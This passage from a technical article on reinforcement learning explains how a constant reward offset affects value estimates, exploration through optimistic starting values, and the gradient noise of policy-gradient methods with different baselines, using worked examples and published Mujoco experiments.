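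Lee also studied a correction that adds γ/(1 − γ) times the average change from each sweep to every estimate. If the only error is that every estimate is off by the same amount k, an ordinary sweep changes each estimate by −(1 − γ)·k and leaves an error of γ·k. The correction then adds −γ·k, which removes the error after a single sweep. However, the correction doesn't change which moves the estimates favour after any sweep, because the corrected and uncorrected estimates always differ by a shared constant.

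An error therefore does no harm as long as the estimates for all actions share it. In the shifted two-move game, one sweep with α = 0.1 raises the estimate for left from 0 to 1.1 and the estimate for right from 0 to 1.2. The estimate for right is already higher, and it stays higher through the thousands of sweeps the estimates need to get close to 1199 and 1200.

Learning from play breaks this symmetry, because the agent updates only the move it has just made. An early update in the shifted game raises one estimate by about 1.2 and leaves the other where it was, while the true gap between the moves is 1. For a long time, the estimates partly record how often the agent has tried each move. (This affects which moves it tries next, so starting values also have a strong influence on exploration.)

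When the value estimates are stored in a table, the part they all share only slows learning. Naik and colleagues note that published bounds on how much experience Q-learning needs contain powers of 1/(1 − γ), and they suggest that removing the shared part might lead to better bounds.

### The shared part of a value and the rest

Naik and colleagues split a value into a part that all states share and a part that depends on the state, using a formula that goes back to David Blackwell's work in 1962. For a policy π in a continuing task,

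V(s) = r(π)/(1 − γ) + h(s) + (a term that vanishes as γ approaches 1)

The formula assumes that the average reward per step, r(π), is the same from every starting state, as it is when the policy keeps returning to the same set of states. The differential value h(s) is the total by which future rewards exceed the average when the agent starts in state s. It can be positive or negative and doesn't depend on γ.

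Suppose the agent in the three-state loop earns its 3 points for moving from A to B. Starting from A, the rewards minus their average of 1 are 2, −1, −1, repeating. The running total cycles through 2, 1 and 0 without settling, so we take its long-run average, which gives h(A) = 1. The same method gives h(B) = −1 and h(C) = 0.

| | Shared part, r(π)/(1 − γ) | Rest in A | Rest in B | Rest in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
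| γ = 0.8 | 5 | 1.1 | −1.1 | −0.1 |
| γ = 0.9 | 10 | 1.1 | −1.0 | 0.0 |
| γ = 0.99 | 100 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0.0 |
| Differential value h(s) | | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Adding c to every reward changes only the shared part. If we add 10 to the rewards in the loop, the shared part at γ = 0.99 becomes 1100, and the states' values still differ by 1 or 2.

The decomposition also shows that whether an offset hurts depends on the average reward r(π) as well as on c. A learner that starts at 0 begins with a shared error of about (r(π) + c)/(1 − γ), so a shift that brings the average reward closer to zero makes the learner's task easier. In the loop, subtracting 1 from every reward would remove the shared error.

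### How approximation error hides the differences

In the shifted two-move game, an error of 0.1% in one estimate was enough to obscure which move was better. A table can correct each estimate separately, but a neural network has to fit all states with one set of weights.

Networks usually learn by reducing the squared error between their estimates and the targets, and the shared part makes up almost all of that error at first. In the shifted two-move game, a network that starts at 0 has errors of 1199 and 1200. Learning to output 1199.5 for both moves would remove more than 99.9999% of the squared error, but the network would still rate left and right equally.

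Training can also create false differences between states as it raises their values toward the new shared level. The last layer of a typical network multiplies a set of internal signals by weights and adds up the results. Suppose the signals add up to 50 in one state and 51 in another, and training raises every weight by 20. The first state's value rises by 1000 and the second's by 1020. This adds a false difference of 20 between two states that may really differ by 1. Later updates can correct the error, but only by adjusting the weights very precisely, and each further increase in the shared level may introduce a new one.

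In principle, a network could store the whole shared part in its output bias and avoid the problem, so we can't calculate from arithmetic alone how much an offset harms a network in practice.

### An offset of 100 on fifteen robot tasks

Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) ran the largest test so far in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*. They trained DDPG, TD3, SAC and PPO on 15 tasks in Mujoco, a physics simulator, then repeated the training with 100 added to every reward. Each result is an average over ten runs of 3 million steps.

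The researchers built the tasks to never end. In five of them, nothing resets the robot to its starting position. One of these is SpecialAnt, a four-legged robot whose legs can bend far enough for it to recover after flipping over. In another five, the simulator resets the robot after a fall or a flip and subtracts 10 from the reward. The last five use the same robots as the second group, but the agent decides when to reset. A reset is an ordinary step and the rewards continue after it, so adding 100 to every reward can't change which policy is best. Adding 100 is also still equivalent to lowering the critic's starting values, by 10,000 at γ = 0.99, the lower of the two discount factors in the study.

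To measure the damage, Wan and colleagues took the average reward over the last 10,000 steps, subtracted the added 100, and compared the result with the average reward without the shift. They counted both from the level of a policy that moves at random:

change = (shifted average − 100 − random average) / (unshifted average − random average) − 1

If a random policy earns 1 per step, normal training reaches 5, and shifted training reaches 103, the change is (103 − 100 − 1)/(5 − 1) − 1, or −50%. A change of −100% means the agent ended up no better than random, and anything lower means it ended up worse.

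| Task | Resets | DDPG | TD3 | SAC | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | none | −96% | −97% | −12% | −99% |
| Reacher | none | −187% | −115% | −120% | −13% |
| SpecialAnt | none | −150% | −31% | +9% | −46% |
| HalfCheetah | after a flip | −93% | −96% | −55% | −70% |
| Hopper | after a fall | −54% | −70% | −21% | −28% |
| Humanoid | after a fall | −106% | −132% | −114% | −46% |
| Walker2d | agent decides | −21% | −30% | −14% | −33% |
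| Median of all 15 tasks | | −93% | −70% | −44% | −38% |

Performance fell in 59 of the 60 combinations of task and algorithm and rose by 9% in the other, SAC on SpecialAnt. In 13 combinations the agent finished worse than random. Wan and colleagues describe the outcome as "catastrophic failure" in almost every case. That description fits DDPG better than PPO, which lost less than 50% on 12 of the 15 tasks.

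Subtracting 100 from every reward, which is the same as starting the critic 10,000 too high, did similar harm, with somewhat smaller median losses of 47% for DDPG, 40% for TD3, 30% for SAC and 34% for PPO. The agent did better with the subtraction in four cases: DDPG on HumanoidStandup, and SAC on HumanoidStandup, SpecialAnt and Swimmer.

These four gains and the one gain from adding 100 are weak evidence that an offset can help. All five come from tasks without resets. Wan and colleagues report that none of the algorithms learned to perform reasonably well in most runs of these tasks, even with the original rewards. When normal training barely beats a random policy, the formula divides by a small number, so a modest improvement becomes a large percentage. This probably explains much of SAC's 244% gain on Swimmer. High starting values may also have led the agents to try more moves in tasks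 where they tended to get stuck.

With the original rewards, SAC finished with about 4 to 13 points per step on the five tasks with automatic resets, so the added 100 was roughly 8 to 24 times as large as the reward the agent was trying to improve. At γ = 0.99, it raised Hopper's values from around 420 to around 10,420. The experiment shows that a very large offset is harmful across many tasks and algorithms, but not how harmful an offset of 1 or 5 would be.

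The researchers also kept each network's learning rate the same at every offset, so some of the loss may come from a learning rate that was too low for values of this size. DDPG and TD3 used Adam, which typically changes each weight by no more than about the learning rate per update, however large the error. At their learning rate of 0.0003, and assuming one update per step, the critic's output bias could have moved by only about 900 in 3 million steps. The rest of the 10,000 had to come from weights on signals that vary from state to state, which is how false differences arise. SAC's critic had a learning rate about three times as high, which may be part of why SAC lost less than DDPG and TD3. PPO subtracts the mean from each batch of advantages, which removes errors common to the whole batch. The study didn't test either explanation.

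The same study includes a test in which the shared part grew without any added constant. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 makes r(π)/(1 − γ) ten times as large for the same policy. With automatic resets, this lowered performance by 42% to 75% on Humanoid and by 8% to 29% on Hopper, depending on the algorithm. On Swimmer, where the baseline was again close to random, the performance of TD3 and SAC rose to several times the baseline. This test isolates the effect of the shared part less well than the one with the added 100, because a higher discount factor also makes the agent give more weight to distant rewards.

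## Choosing the zero point for exploration

Shifting every reward by 100 in either direction harmed almost every learner that Wan and colleagues tested. Much smaller shifts can speed up learning, and their sign matters. An agent that starts all its estimates at 0 compares the moves it has tried with untried moves, whose estimates are still 0. Positive rewards make the tried moves look better, so the agent repeats them, while negative rewards make them look worse, so it tries something else.

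### The two-move game with 3 subtracted

In the original two-move game, with rewards of 1 for left and 2 for right, a starting value of 0 is pessimistic, meaning below the true values. Suppose the agent always takes the move with the highest estimate, uses a step size of 0.1 and happens to try left first. The TD error is 1, so the estimate for left rises to 0.1 while right stays at 0. The agent goes left again, which raises the estimate to about 0.2. The estimate keeps rising towards 100, the value of going left forever, and the agent never finds out that right gives a higher reward.

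The usual remedy, an occasional random move, works slowly here. If the agent moves at random a tenth of the time, about one move in twenty is a random move to the right. Each of these shifts the estimate for right only a tenth of the way to its target, while the estimate for left rises on nearly all the other moves. By a rough calculation with average updates, the estimate for right overtakes the estimate for left after about 3,000 moves, or between 5,000 and 6,000 if the designer has added 10 to both rewards.

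Now subtract 3, so that left gives −2 and right gives −1. The true values become −101 and −100, and a starting value of 0 is optimistic. The first six moves go like this:

| Move | TD error | Estimate for left | Estimate for right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −2.000 | −0.2000 | 0 |
| Right | −1.000 | −0.2000 | −0.1000 |
| Right | −0.999 | −0.2000 | −0.1999 |
| Right | −0.998 | −0.2000 | −0.2997 |
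| Left | −1.998 | −0.3998 | −0.2997 |
| Right | −0.997 | −0.3998 | −0.3994 |

Each time the agent tries a move, its estimate for that move falls, and it switches to the other move as soon as that move's estimate is higher. At first it goes right about twice as often as left, because each try of left lowers the estimate twice as much. As the estimates fall towards −100, it goes left less and less often.

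The number of wrong moves the agent makes while exploring depends on d, the amount the designer subtracts. The agent keeps the two estimates roughly equal as they fall to the true value of the better move, −100·(d − 2). When both are near −m, trying left once lowers the estimate for left by 0.1·(d − 1 − m/100). Adding up the tries needed gives about 1000·ln(d − 1) wrong moves in total.

| Subtracted (d) | Rewards for left, right | Wrong moves in total | Share of wrong moves after 5,000 moves |
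|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1, 0 | at most 1 | 0% |
| 3 | −2, −1 | about 690 | 1% |
| 10 | −9, −8 | about 2,200 | 21% |
| 100 | −99, −98 | about 4,600 | 47% |

Subtracting 2 is ideal because the better move then gives 0 and its estimated value never drops, while the worse move's estimate drops after one try. Subtracting anything between 1 and 2 works equally well. Müller and Kudenko describe the same ideal for potential-based shaping. If the potential of each state is its true optimal value, every optimal move earns a shaped reward of 0 and every other move earns less, so the best starting value lies just below 0 but above the shaped rewards of the other moves. Choosing this potential requires knowing the optimal values, which would make training unnecessary. In the two-move game, the potential is 200, and the shaping subtracts exactly 2 from both rewards.

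### Reaching a goal for the first time

Optimism matters most in games where the reward stays the same until the agent reaches a goal. Two reward schemes are common in such games. A goal reward gives 1 for reaching the goal and 0 on every other step. A step penalty subtracts 1 from each of these rewards, giving 0 for reaching the goal and −1 on every other step. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) summarizes a classical comparison of the two by Sven Koenig and Reid Simmons. For a Q-learner whose value estimates start at 0, the time to learn good behaviour can grow exponentially with the number of states under the goal reward. Under the step penalty, it grows at most in proportion to the number of moves per state times the square of the number of states.

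A corridor of 20 rooms, with the goal beyond the last one, shows how large the difference can be. The agent can only go forward from the first room. In each of the other 19, it can go forward or fall through a trapdoor to the first room.

With the goal reward, every reward is 0 until the first success, so until then every TD error is 0 and the estimates don't change. The agent breaks ties at random and has to choose forward 19 times in a row to succeed. On average, it succeeds in one attempt out of 524,288 and takes about 1.6 million moves to do so.

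With −1 on each step, a step size of 1 and no discounting, an agent that always takes the move with the highest estimate needs at most 609 moves to reach the goal. Write U(s) for the highest estimate in state s. When the agent goes from s to s′, the estimate for its move changes from U(s) to −1 + U(s′). Over the whole search the U terms cancel, because each step begins in the state where the previous one ended, all estimates start at 0, and U is 0 at the goal. After N moves, the estimates in the table therefore add up to −N. But no estimate can fall below −d, where d is the length of the shortest route to the goal that starts with that move. So N can't exceed the sum of d over all moves. The forward moves contribute 20 + 19 + … + 1 = 210 and the 19 trapdoors contribute 21 each, or 399, for a total of 609.

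(The cancellation assumes that no move leaves the agent where it was. Such moves can at most double the bound.)

*Exploration with and without a Map* (Koenig and Simmons, 1993) gives the general bound as proportional to n³ for a game with n states, since each state can have up to n different moves. Koenig and Simmons assume that each move from a given state always has the same outcome, the agent recognizes every state, the game does not change, and every state can be reached from every other. The agent also uses a step size of 1 and makes no random moves.

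No method that starts without knowledge of the game can improve on n³ growth in the worst case. Koenig and Simmons give a game in which any such method may need (n³ − n)/6 steps, or 166,650 for 100 states. In other games, a learner that builds a map as it goes does far better, because optimism encourages the agent to try new moves but doesn't plan a route to them. In one of their examples with 101 states, Q-learning may need at least 62,475 steps, while a version that uses its map to take the shortest known route to the next untried move never needs more than 3,974.

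The designer can also raise the starting values instead of changing the rewards. Koenig and Simmons (1996) prove in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* that either change is enough to make the search tractable. Wiewiora warns that a badly chosen shaping potential can likewise make the search exponentially long.

Random moves don't solve the problem for a pessimistic learner. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022) gives an example in which a learner starts at 0 and makes occasional random moves, and the number of games it needs grows exponentially with their length. With a shaped version of the same rewards, starting at 0 is optimistic, and the number grows only polynomially.

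### Starting values without a reward shift

Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, in *Reward function and initial values*, worked out where the border between optimism and pessimism lies when the agent is still far from the goal. Let every ordinary step give the reward r, and let all estimates start at q. After the first try of a move, its estimate becomes

q + α·(1 − γ)·[r/(1 − γ) − q]

If q is above r/(1 − γ), the values of visited states drop below those of unvisited ones, and the agent explores systematically. If q equals r/(1 − γ), the values don't change and the agent wanders at random. If q is lower, the values of visited states rise and the agent keeps returning to them, which the researchers call "moving round in circles".

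They tested this in a maze of 20 by 20 squares where moves often went in an unintended direction. The goal gave 1 and all other steps gave 0, so the border was at q = 0. Agents with starting values above 0 found the goal sooner in the first trials than agents that started at 0. After some trials they took more steps because they were still visiting other parts of the maze, and this effect grew with the starting value. Agents with starting values below 0 took so long that the researchers left them out of the results.

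In a second task, the agent had to swing a pendulum upright with a motor too weak to lift it directly. It earned 1 for each time step with the pendulum near the top and 0 otherwise. It learned much more easily with a starting value of 0.1 than with 0. Every trial lasted 20 seconds, so the agent couldn't gain by ending a trial early, and the rewards were the same for both starting values. The result is therefore good evidence that optimism itself helps, though the task was small and each setting had ten runs.

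### Shifts with deep networks

Sun and colleagues were apparently the first to study reward shifts as a tool for exploration in deep reinforcement learning. They predicted that a negative shift would make an agent explore more and that a positive shift would make it stick to familiar actions.

| Task | Learner | Shift | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid mazes with 1 at the goal | Q-learning | negative | Faster in mazes of size 15 and 20, about equal up to size 10 |
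| MountainCar and MiniGrid mazes | DQN | −0.5 | Better than no shift |
| HalfCheetah with rare rewards | TD3 | −0.5 and +0.5 | Faster with −0.5, slower with +0.5 |
| Humanoid | TD3 | −5 and +5 | Final score about 60% higher with −5, lower with +5 |
| Five Mujoco robots | TD3 with three critics | −0.5, 0 and +0.5, one per critic | Better than ordinary TD3 on all five |
| Hopper and Walker from logged data | BCQ and CQL | mostly +8 | Better than no shift, while negative shifts did worse |

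Apart from the 60% for Humanoid, most of these results are learning curves from 8 or 10 runs per setting, so the size of the gains is hard to compare. In the five-robot experiment, the agent picked one of its three critics at random for each episode. A control with three unshifted critics did worse on most of the robots, which suggests that the different shifts helped beyond any benefit from the extra networks.

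The researchers also examined random network distillation (RND), a method that gives the agent a bonus for unfamiliar situations. One network has fixed random weights, and another is trained to match its outputs. The bonus is the difference between the two networks' outputs, which shrinks as a situation becomes familiar. Before training, the bonus is close to 1 everywhere, so it acts as a shift of about +1. A DQN with this bonus did worse than a plain DQN. When the researchers subtracted 1 or 1.5 from the bonus so that it was never positive, the DQN with the bonus did better than the plain one.

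Sun, Han and colleagues note in *Exploit Reward Shifting in Value-Based Deep-RL*, the published version of the study, that an agent gets a novelty bonus only after trying a new move. Optimism makes the move attractive before the first try, so the two methods can work together.

Positive shifts can also help an agent that learns from a fixed log of past play. Such an agent can't test its estimates, so if it overestimates a move that is missing from the log, no later experience will correct the error, and the agent will choose that move. Adding a positive constant raises the estimates for logged moves while those for missing moves stay nearer to 0, so the agent prefers the logged moves. BCQ and CQL already discourage unfamiliar moves in other ways, but Sun and colleagues found that a positive shift improved both. The best size varied. On CQL's medium-quality logs, Hopper did better with +1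 than with +8, and Walker did better with +50.

### Controlling a genetic algorithm

Nguyen and colleagues applied shifts to a game in which the agent adjusts a genetic algorithm while it runs. A genetic algorithm improves a candidate solution by repeatedly making altered copies and keeping the best. Its task here, called OneMax, is to find a hidden string of n bits when the only feedback on each candidate is how many of its bits are right. On each round, the agent chooses the number of copies, λ, from 1, 2, 4 and so on up to n. The reward is the increase in correct bits minus the number of candidates checked (about 2λ).

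Without a shift, double DQN did well only on small problems. For n = 50, its best policies were on average 3.23% slower than a policy derived from theory. For n = 300, its best policy needed about 8.6 checks per bit, compared with 6.3 for the theoretical policy and 5.75 for a near-optimal one. The agents tended to get stuck choosing λ = 1 in every state. Dividing all rewards by n helped, but the agents later lost good policies they had found early in training. Raising the share of random moves from 20% to as much as 50% made little difference.

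Nguyen and colleagues attributed this to too little exploration and tried shifting the rewards. Fixed shifts had worked in their earlier studies, but the designer had to tune their size for each problem, so they used an adaptive shift, which sets the constant from statistics of the rewards. With this shift, double DQN matched the theoretical policy and needed far less experience than an earlier method based on automated tuning.

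Optimism alone doesn't explain this case well. Most rewards were negative before any shift, because even λ = 1 uses about two checks per round. A network that started near 0 was therefore already optimistic, yet the agents still got stuck. They had also begun with 10,000 random moves in memory, so they had tried every value of λ many times.

A second explanation is that the shift changed the task. A run ends when the algorithm finds the string, so subtracting a constant from each round's reward penalizes runs with many rounds, and λ = 1 produces many rounds with few checks each. Suppose there is no discounting and one policy needs 400 rounds with 2 checks each, or 800 checks in total, while another needs 60 rounds with 16 checks each, or 960. The first policy is better because it uses fewer checks. If the designer also subtracts 1 per round, the total penalties become 1,200 and 1,020, and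 the second policy is better. In a task where agents wrongly settle on λ = 1, penalizing extra rounds could help even if the agents don't explore more.

Discounting may also have contributed to the original problem. With γ = 0.99, a penalty of 2 per round never adds up to more than 200, however long the run lasts, whereas a large λ subtracts a lot at once. Nguyen and colleagues found that ordinary discounting lowered performance when runs differed greatly in length, and that removing it solved the problem for double DQN.

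### How much of the gain is optimism?

The same doubt applies to the mazes, since MountainCar and MiniGrid normally end when the agent reaches the goal. Here we can calculate what a negative shift does to the task. Suppose the goal gives 1, all other steps give 0, and the game ends at the goal after T steps. Subtracting d from every reward changes the return from γ^(T−1) to

[1 + d·γ/(1 − γ)]·γ^(T−1) − d/(1 − γ)

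The new return is a positive multiple of the old one plus a constant, so the ranking of policies stays the same even though the game's length depends on how the agent plays. But the gaps between policies become much larger. With d = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, the multiplier is 50.5. If the agent is 50 steps from the goal, a two-step detour lowers the original return by 0.012 and the shifted return by 0.61. A neural network can learn the larger difference much more easily.

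Measurements in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* agree with the formula. In one of its test problems, with γ = 0.95, the smallest gap between the best and second-best moves was about 0.0024 under the goal reward and 0.0485 under the step penalty. The second gap is about 20 times the first, and the formula with d = 1 also gives 20.

A negative shift in a game of this kind therefore makes the agent search before it has found the goal, and makes the differences between routes easier to learn afterwards. Sun and colleagues attribute the benefit to the first effect, but their maze experiments can't separate the two. The shift helped only in the larger mazes, which fits either explanation because larger mazes are harder to search and also have smaller gaps near the start.

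If a positive constant c is added to every reward, the multiplier is 1 − c·γ/(1 − γ), which becomes negative once c exceeds (1 − γ)/γ, or about 0.01 at γ = 0.99. Any larger constant makes reaching the goal the worst thing the agent can do. The RND bonus of about 1 per step may have hurt DQN partly because, early in training, the agent earned more by staying in the maze than by finishing.

The results on logged data have a similar problem. A positive constant rewards the Hopper and Walker robots for not falling, so the +8 may have helped for that reason rather than by making the agents avoid unfamiliar moves.

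The result on HalfCheetah with rare rewards is harder to attribute to a change in the task. The robot earned 1 on each step when it moved forward fast enough and 0 otherwise, up to a maximum of 1000 per episode. The standard HalfCheetah runs for a fixed number of steps, so a shift adds the same total to every policy's score. Learning still sped up with −0.5 and slowed down with +0.5. Humanoid episodes, by contrast, normally end when the robot falls, so subtracting 5 from each reward removes most of the incentive to keep standing. If this change in the task were the main effect, the score should have dropped, but it rose by about 60%.

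Two more training runs would separate the effect of optimism from the effect of larger gaps in a goal game. In one, the designer uses the shift but gives the lump sum c/(1 − γ) on the last step, which removes the larger gaps and keeps the optimism. In the other, the designer uses the plain shift but starts all the estimates at c/(1 − γ). The larger gaps remain, but the optimism is gone because every TD error is 0 until the agent finds the goal. Sun and colleagues didn't run this comparison.

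### How networks lose their optimism

A table keeps a move's starting value until the agent tries that move, but every update to a network changes weights that other states and moves share. Suppose an agent has explored one room under a negative shift and its estimates there have fallen by 20. With a table, an unexplored room would look 20 points better. With a network that carries 90% of each change over to similar states, it would look only 2 points better, a difference that ordinary estimation errors can hide.

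Sun and colleagues assume that value estimates for very unfamiliar situations stay near 0. They call this a mild assumption, but it depends on how much the network's inputs in new situations differ from those it has already seen. A new room with the same walls and floor may not differ enough. In the extreme case, the network stores the whole shift in its output bias. It then learns its values quickly, so the offset does no harm, but the estimates for every state stop being optimistic at once and the offset no longer helps exploration.

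Optimistic estimates also fall slowly where the extra exploration isn't useful. With 100 subtracted from both rewards in the two-move game, the agent was still choosing almost at random after 5,000 moves. In a larger game, it would have to lower its estimate for every move in every state in the same way. At γ = 0.99, a shift of −100 makes a network's initial estimates 10,000 too high, while a shift of −0.5 makes them 50 too high. The larger gap leaves more room for approximation error as the estimates fall.

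### How much to subtract

Sun and colleagues say that there is no theory for choosing the constant, but the examples so far give some guidance. In a game with frequent rewards, a good first choice is to subtract slightly more than the highest average reward per step that the agent could plausibly achieve. In the two-move game, this means slightly more than 2. Good Humanoid agents earn about 5 per step, and the shift that worked there was −5. A designer can estimate the highest average reward from the rules, recorded human play or an earlier training run. It is safer to subtract a little too much, because a somewhat high estimate makes the agent waste moves, while a low one may lead it to settle on a poor policy.

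In a game with a single reward at the goal, the size of the constant d subtracted from every reward doesn't affect the search before the first success, at least when the agent keeps its estimates in a table. Until then every shifted reward is −d, so all the estimates are d times what they would be with d = 1, and their order is the same. Subtracting 0.01 produces the same search as subtracting 100. Once the agent reaches the goal, the size matters. If d is less than the goal reward, the final reward is still positive and the agent tends to repeat the move that earned it. If d is greater, even success lowers the estimate and the agent keeps looking elsewhere. About half the goal reward is therefore a reasonable choice, and it matches the −0.5 that worked for DQN. A network needs a shift large enough to outweigh the random differences in its initial outputs, which rules out very small values.

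Any bonus that the algorithm adds to the reward counts together with the constant. When Sun and colleagues tried eight constants with RND, those from −1 to −2.5 worked well, and the most negative slowed learning. Since the bonus starts near +1, the constant and bonus together came to between about 0 and −1.5 at the start of training in the runs that worked well.

If the game can end early, the designer should raise the starting values instead of shifting the rewards, unless the shift preserves the ranking of policies, as it does in a pure goal game. With a network, this means raising the output bias by d/(1 − γ). An adaptive shift needs more care than a fixed one, because the estimates learned under one constant are wrong for the next. The designer should always compare runs by their original rewards, since the shifted scores include the constant.

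This does not apply directly to policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE, which choose moves without comparing value estimates. These methods can also settle on a poor move early, but for different reasons.

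## Gradient noise and the choice of baseline

In REINFORCE, adding a constant to every reward changes the size of each update. In the two-move game, adding 10 to both rewards made every update nearly eight times as large but left the average update unchanged. The agent then needs many more samples to find the average direction, and it may settle on the wrong move before it does. Subtracting a baseline from the return can prevent this, provided that the baseline adjusts to the added constant.

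### Why the average update stays the same

Each REINFORCE update is proportional to the return times ∇ ln π(m | s), the direction that makes the sampled move more likely. This direction is known as the score. In any state, its average over the policy's own moves is zero:

Σ π(m | s) · ∇ ln π(m | s) = Σ ∇π(m | s) = ∇ Σ π(m | s) = ∇1 = 0

The first step works because the derivative of ln x is 1/x, which cancels the probability in front. The third works because the probabilities always sum to 1, so raising the probability of one move lowers the combined probability of the others by the same amount.

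Adding a number K to the return after every move adds K times the score to each update, and these additions average out to zero. This holds even if K differs between states, as long as it doesn't depend on the move. So a baseline that depends only on the state doesn't change the expected update, and adding K to every return has the same effect as lowering the baseline by K.

In a game that never ends, adding c to every reward adds K = c/(1 − γ) to every return, where γ is the discount factor. If the agent can shorten or prolong the game, the added return depends on its moves, so the average update changes and points towards better play in the game with the shifted rewards.

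### How the noise grows with the offset

Write G for the return, u for the score and b for the baseline. One sample gives the gradient estimate g = (G − b)·u. Its variance is the average of |g|² minus the squared length of the average gradient, and only the first of these depends on b. Writing E for an average over the policy's own moves, we get

Var(b) = E[G²·|u|²] − 2b·E[G·|u|²] + b²·E[|u|²] − |E[G·u]|²

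This is a quadratic in b, with its minimum at

b* = E[G·|u|²] / E[|u|²]

and it can also be written as

Var(b) = Var(b*) + (b − b*)²·E[|u|²]

The excess noise grows with the square of the distance between the baseline b and its best value b*. Adding K to every return also raises b* by K, so an unchanged baseline ends up K further below b*.

In the two-move game, each move counts as a complete game with one reward, and θ is the preference for right minus the preference for left. If the agent goes right with probability p, the score is 1 − p after going right and −p after going left. When both moves are equally likely, the scores are 0.5 and −0.5.

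| Rewards for left, right | Baseline | Gradient after left | Gradient after right | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | none | −0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5625 |
| 11, 12 | none | −5.5 | 6 | 0.25 | 33.0625 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 11, 12 | 11.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

With the original rewards, the agent needs 225 samples to estimate the mean gradient with a standard error of 0.05, one fifth of the mean. After the shift, it needs 13,225, about 59 times as many. With the mean reward as the baseline, it needs only one.

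The ratio is almost the same if we use the full discounted returns, which average 150 before the shift and 1150 after it. The variance is then about 5,628 in the original game and 330,628 in the shifted one. Subtracting the average return lowers both variances to about 3.1. The remaining noise comes from the agent's later random moves, and no baseline based on the current state can remove it.

The mean reward is the best baseline here only because the two moves are equally likely. In general, the best baseline, b*, is an average of the returns weighted by their squared scores, and rare moves have large scores. For one-step play in the two-move game, b* is 2·(1 − p) + 1·p, where p is the probability of going right, so each reward is weighted by the probability of the other move. When the agent goes right 90% of the time, b* is 1.1, while the average reward is 1.9.

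*ABC* (2026) uses the same effect to show that using the exact state value as the baseline can make the gradient noisier than using no baseline. With rewards of 0 and 1, the variance is p·(1 − p)³ without a baseline and p·(1 − p)·(1 − 2p)² with the state value. The second is larger when p exceeds 2/3, and at p = 0.9 it is 64 times as large. But this depends on the zero point of the rewards. Adding 10 to both rewards at p = 0.9 raises the variance without a baseline from 0.0009 to about 9.2, while the variance with the state value stays at 0.0576. The example shows that the state value isn't always the best baseline, but it is a poor reason to drop the baseline in a game with an arbitrary offset.

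### Ten moves with rewards near 4

A standard textbook experiment shows the damage in a slightly larger game, a bandit problem, which has one state and where each move gives its reward immediately. Each of 2,000 randomly generated problems had ten possible moves. The moves' true average rewards came from a normal distribution with mean 4 and variance 1, and each reward had added noise with variance 1. A policy-gradient learner played 1,000 moves per problem at step sizes of 0.1 and 0.4, using either the average of its past rewards as a baseline or no baseline. At both step sizes, it found the best move considerably more often with the baseline.

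The first update helps explain the difference. All ten moves start with a probability of 10%. Without a baseline, a reward of 4 at a step size of 0.4 raises the sampled move's probability to about 35%, whichever move it was. If rewards were centred on 0 and the sampled move were average, the first update would be as likely to lower its probability as to raise it.

With the baseline, moving all the rewards up to 4 has no effect on this learner, provided that the program sets the baseline to the first reward before making the first update. If the program starts the baseline at 0 instead, the first update uses the full offset, which at a step size of 0.4 is enough to triple a random move's probability.

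### Which baselines cancel an offset

A running mean takes very little computation, and how fast it adjusts depends on its form. For example, if it starts at 0 and moves 1% of the way to each new return, half of a new offset remains in the updates after 69 returns and a quarter after 138. A running mean is also the same for every state. If an agent spends half its time in positions worth 0 and half in positions worth 100, the mean settles at 50, so the updates still contain an offset of -50 in the first kind of position and +50 in the second.

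If the agent can play several games from the same position, it can compare each return with the mean of the others. The constant adds the same amount to both numbers, so it cancels immediately if all the games contain the same number of rewards. Leaving out the game's own return keeps the baseline independent of the move. Including it multiplies the expected update by (m − 1)/m for a group of m games, which makes the step smaller but keeps its direction. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) analyses an update that subtracts the whole group's mean and divides by m − 1 instead of m, which is exactly equivalent to subtracting the mean of the others and dividing by m.

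When a gradient is averaged over eight one-step games with two equally likely actions, its variance is 0.07 for rewards of 1 and 2, and 4.1 for rewards of 11 and 12. Using the mean reward of the other seven games as each game's baseline reduces the variance to 0.002 in both cases. This baseline requires the agent to replay the same position, which is easy in a simulator but often impossible elsewhere.

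A learned state value gives each state its own baseline without any replaying. But the critic must first absorb the offset. Suppose all its estimates are still k too low. How much of this error reaches the actor depends on how the program calculates advantages:

- The full return minus the state's estimated value is too high by k.
- A single TD error is too high by only (1 − γ)·k, since most of a shared error cancels.
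- PPO usually adds up TD errors with weights that shrink by a factor γ·λ per step. This sum is too high by (1 − γ)·k/(1 − γ·λ).

With c = 10 and γ = 0.99, a critic that starts at the right level for the original rewards has k = 1000. The three errors are then 1000, 10 and, for λ = 0.95, about 168, while the true advantages in the two-move game are only 0.5 and −0.5.

These errors shrink only as the critic learns, and it is slow to correct an error that all its estimates share. The actor keeps updating its policy meanwhile, so an agent with a value baseline is sensitive to the offset early in training but not later. Raising the critic's starting values by c/(1 − γ) removes this sensitivity from the first update onward.

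Critic errors that differ between states are worse, because they can bias the update when the program uses TD errors. The bias comes from errors in the next state's estimate, which depends on the move. Subtracting the current state's estimate, which the move doesn't affect, adds no bias however wrong the estimate is. An offset makes bias more likely when the critic is a neural network, because raising all the values often creates false differences between them.

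### Equal noise, different outcomes

Baselines equally far above and below b* give the same variance. In the two-move game at equal probabilities, for example, the variance is about 18.1 whether we add 7 to both rewards or subtract 10 from both. But the agent becomes more likely to repeat any move it tries when the rewards are 8 and 9, and less likely to do so when they are −9 and −8.

In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) tested whether baselines affect learning only by changing the gradient noise. They compared b* + ε with b* − ε, which have the same variance and the same expected update. With the lower baseline, the policy quickly put nearly all its probability on actions it had already tried, which they call committal behaviour. The policy stayed random for longer with the higher baseline, which they call non-committal behaviour.

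Most of their results concern the natural policy gradient, a method that adjusts each update for how strongly it affects the move probabilities. For a softmax policy in a one-state game, it adds α·(r − b)/π(m) to the preference for the sampled move m and leaves the other preferences unchanged. Unlike ordinary REINFORCE, it doesn't slow down as the policy becomes more deterministic.

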